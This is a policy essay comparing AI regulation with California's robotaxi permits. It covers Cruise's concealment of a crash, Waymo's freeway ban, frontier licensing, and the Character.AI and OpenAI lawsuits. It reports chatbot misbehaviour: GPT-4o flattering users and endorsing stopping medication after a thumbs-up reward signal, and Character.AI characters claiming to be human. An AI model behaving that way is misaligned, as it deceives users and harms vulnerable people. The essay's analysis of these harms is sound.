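xAI seems to have put very little effort into safety. Vergnolle cites internal documents that reportedly put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users, and concludes that xAI removed guardrails or never built them for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. Legal pressure has a good chance of working on such a developer, because it only has to copy what others do.

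Since 2 December 2026, the EU has required such safeguards directly, through a ban on "nudification" tools, which undress people in photographs. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) explains that providers may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate safeguards against making these images, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection. Unlike X's duty to assess its own risks, the ban applies even if a company hasn't identified the risk. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needs another rule when it has not vigorously enforced its existing ones.

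Enforcement of the ban is already uneven. In the week before it took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework to enforce it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). A day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too soon to judge a law, but the ban is more likely to change Grok than to close those sites, because xAI also has a social network and a general-purpose chatbot to sell in Europe, while the sites have no other business to protect.

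## California's permits for driverless cars

In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways within a week of the incidents that prompted the ban. Ofcom has spent almost eleven months on its case against X without reaching a decision. The main difference is that Waymo needs the state's permission to operate, which the state can narrow overnight, whereas Ofcom has to show that X broke its duties before it can fine the company.

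### How the permits work

A robotaxi company needs permits from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether its cars may drive themselves on public roads. It issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means operating outside a test programme. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry passengers. The CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* describes pilot schemes, in which rides must be free, and deployment schemes, in which the company may charge fares. Both require the matching DMV permit first.

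California's DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that makers of ordinary cars must complete 50,000 test miles at each phase. Under the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, they must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe. They must define where and when the car can drive itself, and certify that it cannot do so anywhere else. They need new approval to add an area or type of road. Applicants must also show that they can pay damages, which partly solves Shavell's judgment-proof problem.

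Once the cars are in service, the company sends the DMV crash reports and quarterly figures on miles driven and cars that got stuck. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company then has 72 hours to pass the notice to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks it as a priority.

The DMV can suspend or revoke a permit, but it can also cut the number of cars, limit their hours, keep them off certain roads or require a human on board. It normally gives 30 days' notice, but gives none if the cars pose an imminent hazard or the company has misrepresented their safety. The company can demand a hearing within 21 days, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The DMV lifts it only once it is satisfied that the company has dealt with the problem.

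### What Cruise showed the regulators

In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission approved permits for Waymo and Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, to charge fares in San Francisco. The city had asked the commission to set safety requirements before allowing any expansion, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023).

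Less than two months later, on 2 October, a human driver hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7 mph.

Cruise spoke to three regulators the next day, including the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for car safety. It gave none of them a full spoken or written account.

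| Regulator | What Cruise provided on 3 October 2023 | When the regulator got the rest |
|---|---|---|
| DMV | A video that ended when the car first stopped | Full video on 13 October, after another agency had mentioned the dragging |
| CPUC | A phone call that left out the dragging | Full video on 19 October |
| NHTSA | A call and a written report that left out the dragging, and a copy of the full video | Corrected report on 3 November |

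The first two rows follow the DMV's suspension order (California DMV, 2023) and CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner’s and Assigned Administrative Law Judge’s Ruling* (2023). The NHTSA case is less clear-cut. Cruise tried to play the whole video on the call, but technical problems cut off the dragging, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. The written report is harder to excuse, because the form asked for "post-crash details" and Cruise left out the dragging again ten days after the crash.

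On 24 October 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits indefinitely, which automatically suspended its CPUC authority to carry passengers without a driver. The DMV said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Because the DMV gave both reasons, nobody can tell from this case how long Cruise would have lost its permits if it had immediately described how its car dragged a pedestrian. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars (Fortune, 2024).

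### The fines and the permit

The fines came much later and were small. In June 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the CPUC $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 a day for 15 days of withholding information (Claims Journal (2024)). It paid NHTSA $1.5m under a *Consent Order* of September 2024, which also required two years of extra reporting. In November 2024 it admitted giving NHTSA a false record and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. The three penalties total about $2.1m. Cruise also reportedly paid the injured woman nearly four times as much, $8m, in a settlement (SFist (2024)).

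Losing the permit cost Cruise far more than the fines, although no one can say exactly how much. Krisher (2024), in *GM to retreat from robotaxis*, reports that Cruise had more than $10bn in operating losses since 2016, an average of over $3m a day. The fines therefore came to less than one day's losses. GM had planned for Cruise to bring in $1bn a year by 2025. After the suspension, Cruise laid off about a quarter of its staff and lost much of its leadership, and in December 2024 GM stopped funding its robotaxis.

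The suspension was probably not the only reason Cruise closed. GM (2024) blamed the time and money needed to expand, and growing competition, and expected to save more than $1bn a year by restructuring Cruise. Ford had closed its own self-driving venture two years earlier because it did not expect to make a profit for years. Cruise was losing so much money that it might have closed anyway. But the suspension kept Cruise off the road for months while Waymo expanded, which must have made competition a bigger problem.

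The gap between the fines and the value of the permit also affects whether a company will be honest. Let L be the cost of losing the permit and F the fine for concealment. Suppose that an honest report leads to suspension with probability s, and that a regulator discovers a concealed accident with probability d and then both suspends the permit and imposes the fine. Concealment pays if

d(L + F) < sL

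When the fine F is tiny compared with the potential loss L, as when a company with hundreds of millions at stake faces a $2m fine, this is nearly the same as d < s. The company then has a reason to be honest only if the regulator is more likely to catch a lie than to suspend a company that tells the truth. California caught this lie partly because several agencies were looking at the same crash and talked to each other. A single regulator might have relied on the shortened video for much longer.

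### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, began offering freeway rides around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. It paused them in May 2026 because several cars had driven into freeway sections closed for construction. In June, after at least 13 such incidents, it recalled nearly 3,900 cars to fix the software, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). Freeway rides resumed in July.

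On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the DMV judged Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard" and on 11 November barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

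Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too, though California has no power over those. It had offered freeway service in five of its 13 operating areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The same software drives the cars everywhere, so a hazard in California presumably existed in the other markets too. Waymo may also have wanted to avoid a similar order from another state, or a crash that would make California's order harder to lift.

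Later in November Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report that the recalls cover 3,871 vehicles and that Waymo had already sent out an update for the intersection problem. It was still working on a remedy for closed lanes. The bar on freeway driving has no end date, and Waymo's cars still run on city streets.

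The June recall was a technical fix that apparently didn't work well enough. A second recall without a remedy would have left the cars on the freeway, but the DMV could remove the danger to construction workers without knowing how to correct the software. The long-term solution is still technical, and the DMV's ban gives Waymo a commercial reason to find it.

### What the restriction costs if the cars are safer

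Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which Fortune reported in November. If that holds for the miles California has stopped, stopping them could lead to more injuries. If human drivers took over all of that travel, they would have 100 injury crashes for every 18 that Waymo's cars would have had.

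The actual harm is probably much smaller. Waymo only began carrying the public on freeways in 2025 and stopped for part of 2026, so most of those 270 million miles must have been on other roads, where speeds and hazards are different. The average is therefore weak evidence about freeways and even weaker evidence about freeway construction zones. A count of injury crashes would also have missed the November incidents, because nobody was hurt. Some passengers will also take a slower route in the same Waymo instead of riding with a human driver.

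The 82% figure is a much better argument against taking Waymo off the road entirely. California's rules appear to allow a full suspension, since the DMV may immediately suspend vehicles subject to an open federal recall of their driving system. The DMV instead restricted the one type of road where the failure kept happening. If it could only have suspended Waymo entirely or done nothing, either choice would have been worse for safety, based on Waymo's own numbers.

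### Proposals to license frontier models

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a US Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license AI development above some level of capability and could revoke licences. At the same hearing, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a safety review before wide release, like the one for new medicines. IBM's Christina Montgomery preferred to regulate particular uses of AI. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4.

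*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) made a more detailed proposal for safety standards, registration and reporting, with licensing as one way to make developers comply. President Biden adopted only the reporting part. His executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to share their safety test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Later that year Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would bar developers from releasing an advanced model unless they joined a federal testing programme.

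Anthropic's Mythos model made the issue more urgent in April 2026. Anthropic judged the model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company itself decided to withhold it from general release and give access to selected organisations, which could use it to repair their own systems. The federal government at first responded by widening voluntary testing. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already had agreements to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, and in May it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

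Congress has not enacted any of these licensing proposals, and California's law on frontier developers requires reports rather than permission. The EU's AI Act is stricter, but it doesn't require approval before release either. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them or restrict a model. China comes closest to requiring a licence, since companies there must pass a security assessment and register a public chatbot before launch. Much of that assessment concerns banned content, so it is a poor guide to whether licensing would prevent a catastrophe.

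### How far the comparison holds

Injury crashes per mile are a natural measure of a car's safety, and human drivers provide a benchmark. Frontier models have no equivalent measure or benchmark. A developer can count how often a model refuses dangerous requests in a test, but nobody knows what refusal rate would make a catastrophe acceptably unlikely, or whether the model would behave the same way outside the test.

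California's permits rely on this advantage less than one might expect. The DMV has to judge that a car poses no "unreasonable risk", a standard with no numerical threshold, and 50,000 test miles are far too few to measure an injury rate. By a standard statistical rule, a car that drives 50,000 miles without an injury crash could still have a true rate as high as 3 in 50,000, or 60 per million miles, which is many times the human rate. The convincing evidence about Waymo came from the hundreds of millions of miles it drove after it had permission. Pre-release tests of frontier models are also too small to measure rare failures, but those failures may be too harmful for society to rely on learning from them after release.

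California could also limit where driverless cars operate, for example by closing freeways to Waymo and leaving city streets open. A regulator can't restrict a frontier model by location in the same way, because the same model helps one person with homework and another with a cyberattack. It could instead limit who has access, as Anthropic did with Mythos, or require filters on certain subjects. Giving vetted organisations access before the public is probably the closest equivalent to a freeway restriction. It would be less secure, because a customer can share an account or a thief can steal the model, while a Waymo on the freeway is easy to spot.

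Road accidents happen in public. Police, passengers and bystanders saw what Waymo's cars did in November, and video of the traffic-break incident spread quickly online. Even so, Cruise hid part of a crash from California's regulators for more than a week. An AI developer could hide harm from its model far more easily, because the harm may occur out of public view and the developer holds most of the records. A licensing agency would need access to those records, and the penalties for misleading it would need to be large compared with the value of the licence.

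The difference in expertise may be the easiest to reduce. The DMV has long experience with roads, and its rules let it consult outside experts on a company's safety case. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has experience testing models, but it doesn't yet have an agreed standard for judging a model's safety case, because the researchers who build models still disagree about what would count as proof.

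### Capture, delay and models from elsewhere

Altman's request for licensing made some people fear that OpenAI wanted to keep out smaller rivals. Regulatory capture occurs when an agency serves the companies it is meant to control, either by making life hard for their competitors or by going easy on them. California offers some evidence both for and against capture. The CPUC expanded robotaxi service despite the city's request for safety requirements first, and later refused calls for an independent investigation of Cruise. But the DMV has acted against both of the leading companies, which seems inconsistent with capture.

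Entry seems affordable in California, where an application costs $3,275 and the test miles are a small expense for anyone building a fleet. A licence for frontier AI could be far more expensive if it required months of outside testing. Supporters reply that it could apply only above a high threshold of computing power or capability, where every developer is already rich. This would protect start-ups at first, but as costs fall, more of them would cross the threshold unless the agency kept raising it.

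Delay is a more serious objection to licensing AI than to licensing cars, because developers release new models so often. Delay can also reduce safety by keeping a model that finds software flaws from the people who repair them. California avoids some of the delay by licensing the conditions under which the cars operate. Waymo needs an amended permit to enter a new area, but the rules do not list an ordinary software update among the changes that require one. A frontier licence could similarly cover a developer and its safeguards, and require a new review only when a model gained a dangerous ability or the developer gave it to many more people. That would be faster, but updates can change a model's behaviour in ways its developer does not notice.

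The hardest objection to answer is that licensing is hard to enforce on models that foreign companies release or whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. A robotaxi has to be on California's roads to carry passengers there, so police can impound it if it runs under a suspended permit, but a downloaded model can run anywhere and no agency can take it back. Strict licensing at home might even push users towards unlicensed models from abroad.

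Large foreign developers usually want American customers, so a licensing rule could apply to their commercial services much as the EU's rules apply to xAI. It could also stop domestic companies from releasing dangerous weights. Permission matters most before release because the weights cannot be restricted afterward. The rule would not stop a criminal from using weights that a foreign company had already published. If those models trail the best licensed ones, licensing could still give defenders some months to prepare, but a lasting limit would need other governments to impose similar rules.

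## The lawsuits against Character.AI

Character.AI's app lets people talk with AI "characters" that imitate fictional heroes, celebrities or therapists. The company didn't need anyone's permission to offer these chatbots to 14-year-olds, whereas Waymo needed California's permission to put its cars on the freeway. The best-known legal challenge to Character.AI came from the mother of a 14-year-old who had died. Within two years of her lawsuit, the company had barred teenagers from open-ended chat, settled with several families and filed for bankruptcy.

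### The death of Sewell Setzer

Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI in April 2023 and died by suicide on 28 February 2024, aged 14. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in a Florida federal court on 22 October 2024, according to Law360's docket page for *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. She named as defendants the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, Google, and its parent company, Alphabet. In her *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024), Garcia accused AI developers of deliberately giving chatbots human qualities to blur fiction and reality.

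The *Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarises Megan Garcia's allegations about the death of her son, Sewell. He became addicted to the app within a couple of months. He mostly talked with characters from *Game of Thrones*, some of the conversations were romantic or sexual, and he was messaging one of the characters shortly before he died. Many characters insisted they were real people when users asked. The app did not check users' ages, and until August 2024 it was rated for ages 12 and over.

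Sewell's parents noticed that he was withdrawing and took him to a therapist, but none of the three found the cause. The therapist didn't know about the app and blamed social media. Garcia could make detailed allegations because the conversations survived in writing. A family that never found such conversations would probably not sue, which lowers Shavell's q, the chance that a developer has to pay.

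Shazeer and De Freitas had developed a conversational model called LaMDA at Google and wanted to release it in 2021. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies, and they left that November to found Character.AI. In August 2024, less than three months before Garcia sued, Character.AI announced a $2.7bn deal that gave Google a licence to its model and took both founders back to Google.

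### What the judge decided

On 20 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the lawsuit proceed. At that stage a US court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. Conway did not decide whether anyone was liable or whether a chatbot had caused Sewell's death.

Character.AI argued that it provided a service, so product liability did not apply. Courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products, and they have rejected claims over the content of video games and *Dungeons & Dragons*. But in 2022 a Florida court had treated Lyft's app as a product in a case where the plaintiff claimed that the app had distracted a driver and caused a crash. Conway took the same approach and allowed Garcia to bring product liability claims over the app's design, but not over ideas that the characters expressed. Garcia's complaints about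 the design included the missing age checks, the characters' human mannerisms and the lack of any way to exclude indecent content.

The distinction between design and expression will be hard to apply to language models. A missing age check is clearly part of a product's design. A character that stammers or claims to be human does so because of how its developer built and trained it, but the user receives a string of words. If courts treat training as design, a jury can decide whether a developer trained its model safely enough, but if they treat the result as expression, much of what safety training controls falls outside product liability. Conway counted the mannerisms as design and did not need to decide how far that reasoning extends.

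The company also argued that the First Amendment barred every claim because users had a right to receive what the characters wrote. Conway agreed that it could assert its users' rights, but she was not yet prepared to hold that the output was speech. Character.AI had compared its characters with those in video games, which the Constitution protects, but had not properly explained how the two were alike. In Conway's view, speech has to express something. She cited Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had questioned whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners leave it to an AI model to identify hateful posts.

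Free-speech advocates objected to the ruling. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* describes the court's analysis as cursory, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) criticises the idea that a chatbot's words might not be speech. The digital-rights groups CDT and EFF supported an immediate appeal in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025). The critics' case seems strong when someone asks a chatbot about politics or religion, because the answer conveys ideas regardless of who or what wrote it. It is weaker against Garcia's design claims, because a duty to check ages restricts speech less than a duty to keep characters from saying certain things.

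Google also remained a defendant. Conway held that Garcia had alleged enough to treat it as the maker of a component and as a company that knowingly helped to distribute a defective product. To support the allegation that Google knew, Garcia cited, among other things, Google's own research into the dangers of its chatbots. This gives companies a reason not to study such dangers, because their research can be used against them. Negligence law partly offsets that incentive, since a company can be liable for harm it could have foreseen, but aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge.

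Conway dismissed only one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida law typically requires offensive physical contact for such a claim, and the alleged conduct was not directed at Garcia. Garcia voluntarily dropped Alphabet as a defendant. The founders argued that a Florida court had no power over them, and Conway allowed them to raise that argument again after Garcia had 90 days to gather evidence.

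### What Character.AI changed

Character.AI first tried to make its chatbots safer for teenagers and only later removed teenagers from open-ended chat.

| Date | Pressure on the company | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | Adds a suicide-prevention pop-up and tighter limits on content for minors |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue | Introduces a separate, more restricted model for under-18s |
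| March 2025 | | Offers parents weekly activity reports |
| May 2025 | Conway lets Garcia's case proceed | |
| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) questions seven chatbot companies, another family sues and Garcia testifies to the Senate | |
| October 2025 | California enacts a law on companion chatbots, and two US senators propose barring minors from AI companions | Announces the end of open-ended chat for under-18s |
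| November 2025 | | Completes the change by the 25th |

The separate model was the kind of remedy that supporters of safety training would recommend. Less than a year later, the company stopped offering teenagers open-ended chat with any model. Nolan (2025) reports in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* that the company first limited them to two hours a day, then phased the chats out, and promised other features such as making videos and stories. The company also introduced a new system for estimating users' ages.

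A ban is easier to check than a model's behaviour, because an outsider can see whether a 15-year-old's account opens a chat, but enforcing it still depends on knowing users' ages. State attorneys general later complained that the ban covered only users whom the company correctly identified as minors, that teenagers could get around it, and that it did not cover a feature called Stories. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called it a "good first step" but told Nolan that it left in place the design features that make people, including adults, emotionally dependent. She also worried about how a sudden cut-off would affect teenagers who were already dependent.

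### Why it shut teenagers out

Character.AI attributed the ban at least partly to regulators' questions, and the timing is consistent with that. The company announced the ban on 29 October 2025, a year after Garcia sued and five months after Conway's ruling, but only about seven weeks after the FTC began its inquiry. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced their bill the day before the announcement. The company must have been preparing the ban for longer than a day, although it could have expected the bill.

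The lawsuits probably mattered more than the company's explanation suggests. A defendant has little reason to admit publicly that lawsuits forced it to act, and the cases were multiplying. Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* lists one filed on 15 September, the day before Garcia (2025) testified to the Senate. Garcia's own lawsuit also helped prompt the regulators' interest. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes a court filing in which the states say that several of them began investigating after a wrongful death lawsuit in 2024. The threat of government action then seems to have made the problem urgent.

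The ban may also have cost Character.AI little. By March 2025, the company had about 21.6 million registered US accounts, of which 2.1 million, or 10%, had a declared age under 18. The true share was surely higher, since some teenagers lie about their age. But the company had to pay for computing power even for users who paid nothing, and it was spending far more on computing than it earned. The same legal pressure might have achieved less against a company that made most of its profit from teenagers.

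### A settlement without answers

On 7 January 2026, Google and Character.AI told federal courts that they had agreed to settle several lawsuits, including cases over the suicides of two teenagers. Some press accounts date Garcia's settlement to 2025, but Law360 bases the January date on the court filings. Law360 reported that the deal was still pending in February, when two sets of lawyers were fighting over fees. The dismissals followed in October 2026.

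Public accounts of the settlement do not give the amount or how Google and Character.AI divided it, and both matter for deterrence. If Google paid most of it, the settlement shows large companies that licensing a start-up's technology and hiring its founders can be expensive even without buying the start-up. The settlement would deter Google much less if Character.AI or its insurers paid.

The settlement also left open whether a chatbot is a product and whether its output is speech. No appeals court ruled on either question, and a trial judge's preliminary ruling does not bind other courts. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, predicted that the ruling would encourage more cases but warned that early victories like this might offer plaintiffs false hope. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, counted more than 20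 lawsuits pending against OpenAI alone by June, so other courts will have to answer the same questions. They will not have a jury's verdict on whether Character.AI's design caused a death, or the evidence a trial would have made public about how the company trained and tested its characters.

### An empty company

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50m.

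Character.AI blamed its bankruptcy on high costs, possible liability from lawsuits, and its dealings with regulators. The costs look like the bigger problem. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures from the chief executive's court declaration, which 404 Media obtained. The company spent $56.1m on computing from January to August 2026, about $7m a month, but its monthly revenue had never exceeded $5.3m. It would have lost money even without the lawsuits or any staff costs. The lawsuits may still have hastened the bankruptcy by deterring investors, whose money kept other unprofitable AI companies in business.

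Character.AI's bankruptcy makes it an example of a judgment-proof defendant, and it lost most of its value before any judgment. The bankruptcy auction in December 2026 brought offers of about $45m in cash, one-sixtieth of what Google's 2024 deal was worth. An AI company can lose its value this quickly because much of that value lies in its staff, and creditors cannot stop them from leaving. *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room* (Siegler, 2026) notes that Karandeep Anand, who ran the company after the founders left, moved to Disney in September 2026 and took many of the technical staff along. Disney then bid $20m for a licence to the company's intellectual property.

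Google's deal was also a licence rather than a purchase of the company, as McKim (2026) explains in *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups*. A merger would normally have passed Character.AI's liabilities to Google, but under the licence they stayed with the start-up, which was running out of money.

Garcia's lawyers got around much of this by suing Google directly, and Conway's ruling gave them a defendant that could pay almost any award. Families harmed by a start-up without a rich partner would not have that option. California makes robotaxi companies show that they can pay damages before they get a permit, but chatbot companies face no such requirement. A start-up that expects to be either very valuable or bankrupt within a few years has little reason to fear a judgment if it goes bankrupt.

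The founders' incentives depend on whether courts can hold them personally liable, which the settlement left undecided. Garcia alleged that they had set up Character.AI to get around Google's safety rules. Kentucky's attorney general sued both the company and the founders in January 2026, so the question could still come up in that case.

### The states and the users' chats

Kentucky was the only state that had sued before the company filed for bankruptcy, though Pennsylvania's medical board had brought its own action over a character that allegedly posed as a licensed doctor. Other states had investigated and tried without success to negotiate terms. Most states therefore entered the bankruptcy with possible claims for penalties but no judgments to collect. Bankruptcy generally pauses private lawsuits against a company but lets governments keep enforcing their laws, although they usually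 have to collect any money through the bankruptcy court like other creditors.

The states have focused on the terms of the sale. On 14 October a coalition of attorneys general asked for stronger age checks, limits on minors' chats, the removal of characters posing as doctors or therapists, and a chance for users to delete their data before the sale. They initially got little of this. According to Rijo's *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (2026), the judge was set in early November to overrule their objections to the bidding rules. Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026) reports that the draft sale contract left out all nine of their conditions.

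Smirks and Pangs won the app in the December auction with a bid of more than $32m, of which $24.7m is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The buyer plans to keep the service running and will take over about 21 million accounts and their chat histories. Character.AI promises in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that no under-18 accounts or data will transfer. The promise protects only the teenagers Character.AI has identified, and the states believe it recorded many others as adults.

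The court still has to approve the sale, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December. Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) proposes to sell the assets free of existing claims as far as the law allows, so people with claims over past harm would mostly have to seek payment from the sale proceeds, alongside other creditors. The new owner would be liable for any harm it causes, but it may not be able to pay much either. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reports that the first disclosed bidder, Smirks and Pangs, was formed a day before Character.AI picked it. The states also point out that the ban on teenagers' open-ended chats is voluntary, so the buyer could reverse it unless the court or state law requires it to keep the ban.

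## GPT-4o's sycophancy and the lawsuits against OpenAI

Character.AI ran out of money before any court decided whether its chatbots had caused a death. OpenAI, whose ChatGPT has more than a billion users, could pay almost any award, so the lawsuits against it are a better test of whether liability changes what a developer does. The lawsuits have moved more slowly than OpenAI's own response. In April 2025 the company took three days to start withdrawing an update that had made GPT-4o far too eager to please. The first family to blame GPT-4o for a death sued that August, and the California cases were still unresolved in December 2026.

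### How user feedback made GPT-4o more sycophantic

OpenAI first blamed too much reliance on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It gave a longer account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores the model's answers with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

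An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs give them 0.5 and 0.9. If user feedback has weight w, an answer's total score is

(1 − w) × main signal + w × user feedback

The frank answer scores higher as long as the weight w is below one third. Two changes that each raise w from 0 to 0.2 do no damage when tested separately, but together they raise it to 0.4. The flattering answer then scores 0.72 to the frank answer's 0.68, and training starts to favour flattery. OpenAI has not published its real weights.

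OpenAI found that, besides flattering users excessively, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former federal technologists, lists users' reports from those few days, including one that ChatGPT had endorsed a decision to stop taking medication.

### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users before the full release and compared their reactions with those of users on the old model. The users who tried the update liked it, but this test relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the update had trained the model to earn, so a more flattering model was likely to do well. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered malicious users. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although sycophancy was against its published rules for its models and, as Georgetown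 Law points out, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere had already released tests for it.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the user data was good, and later called this the wrong decision. The company says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. According to a more critical New York Times report, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, an internal team warned that a planned update was sycophantic, but managers overrode the team because they cared more about how often users returned. The lawsuits may make public internal messages that could show which account is right.

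OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it edited the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI could move this quickly because it still had the old model and did not have to work out how to train sycophancy out of GPT-4o. The version it restored, from March, was still sycophantic, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima. The rollback fixed a sudden deterioration that users were mocking on social media, but the milder sycophancy that remained was harder to see and had been reaching users for longer.

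### From one lawsuit to 33

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide on 11 April after months of conversations with ChatGPT, according to the family's law firm, Edelson PC (2026). They allege that GPT-4o made him dependent on it, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Their claims include wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports.

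Adam died two weeks before the April update, so the update cannot have contributed to his death. The version in service when he died was probably the March one, which OpenAI later restored.

Seven more suits followed on 6 November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025). The surviving plaintiffs blame the model for their delusions and report lost reputations, debt and involuntary commitment to hospital.

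California courts can bring similar cases before one judge to avoid repeated work and conflicting rulings. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) did this for 12 cases on 3 February 2026. OpenAI supported the move, while the Raines opposed it. The order also paused every case until a judge took over the group, which blocked new motions about evidence or the legal validity of the claims. The Raines, who had sued months before the others, probably had the most to lose from waiting.

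Progress since then has been mostly organisational. In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, and the parties were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

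### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). If the court agrees, the strict product liability claims would fail and the families would have to rely on other claims, such as negligence. The Florida judge in Garcia's case against Character.AI allowed product claims over an app's design, but that ruling does not bind California courts.

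OpenAI also disputes that ChatGPT caused the harm. In its November 2025 answer to the Raines, it blamed Adam's misuse of the chatbot, which it said breached its terms of use, and pointed out that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a separate federal case over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

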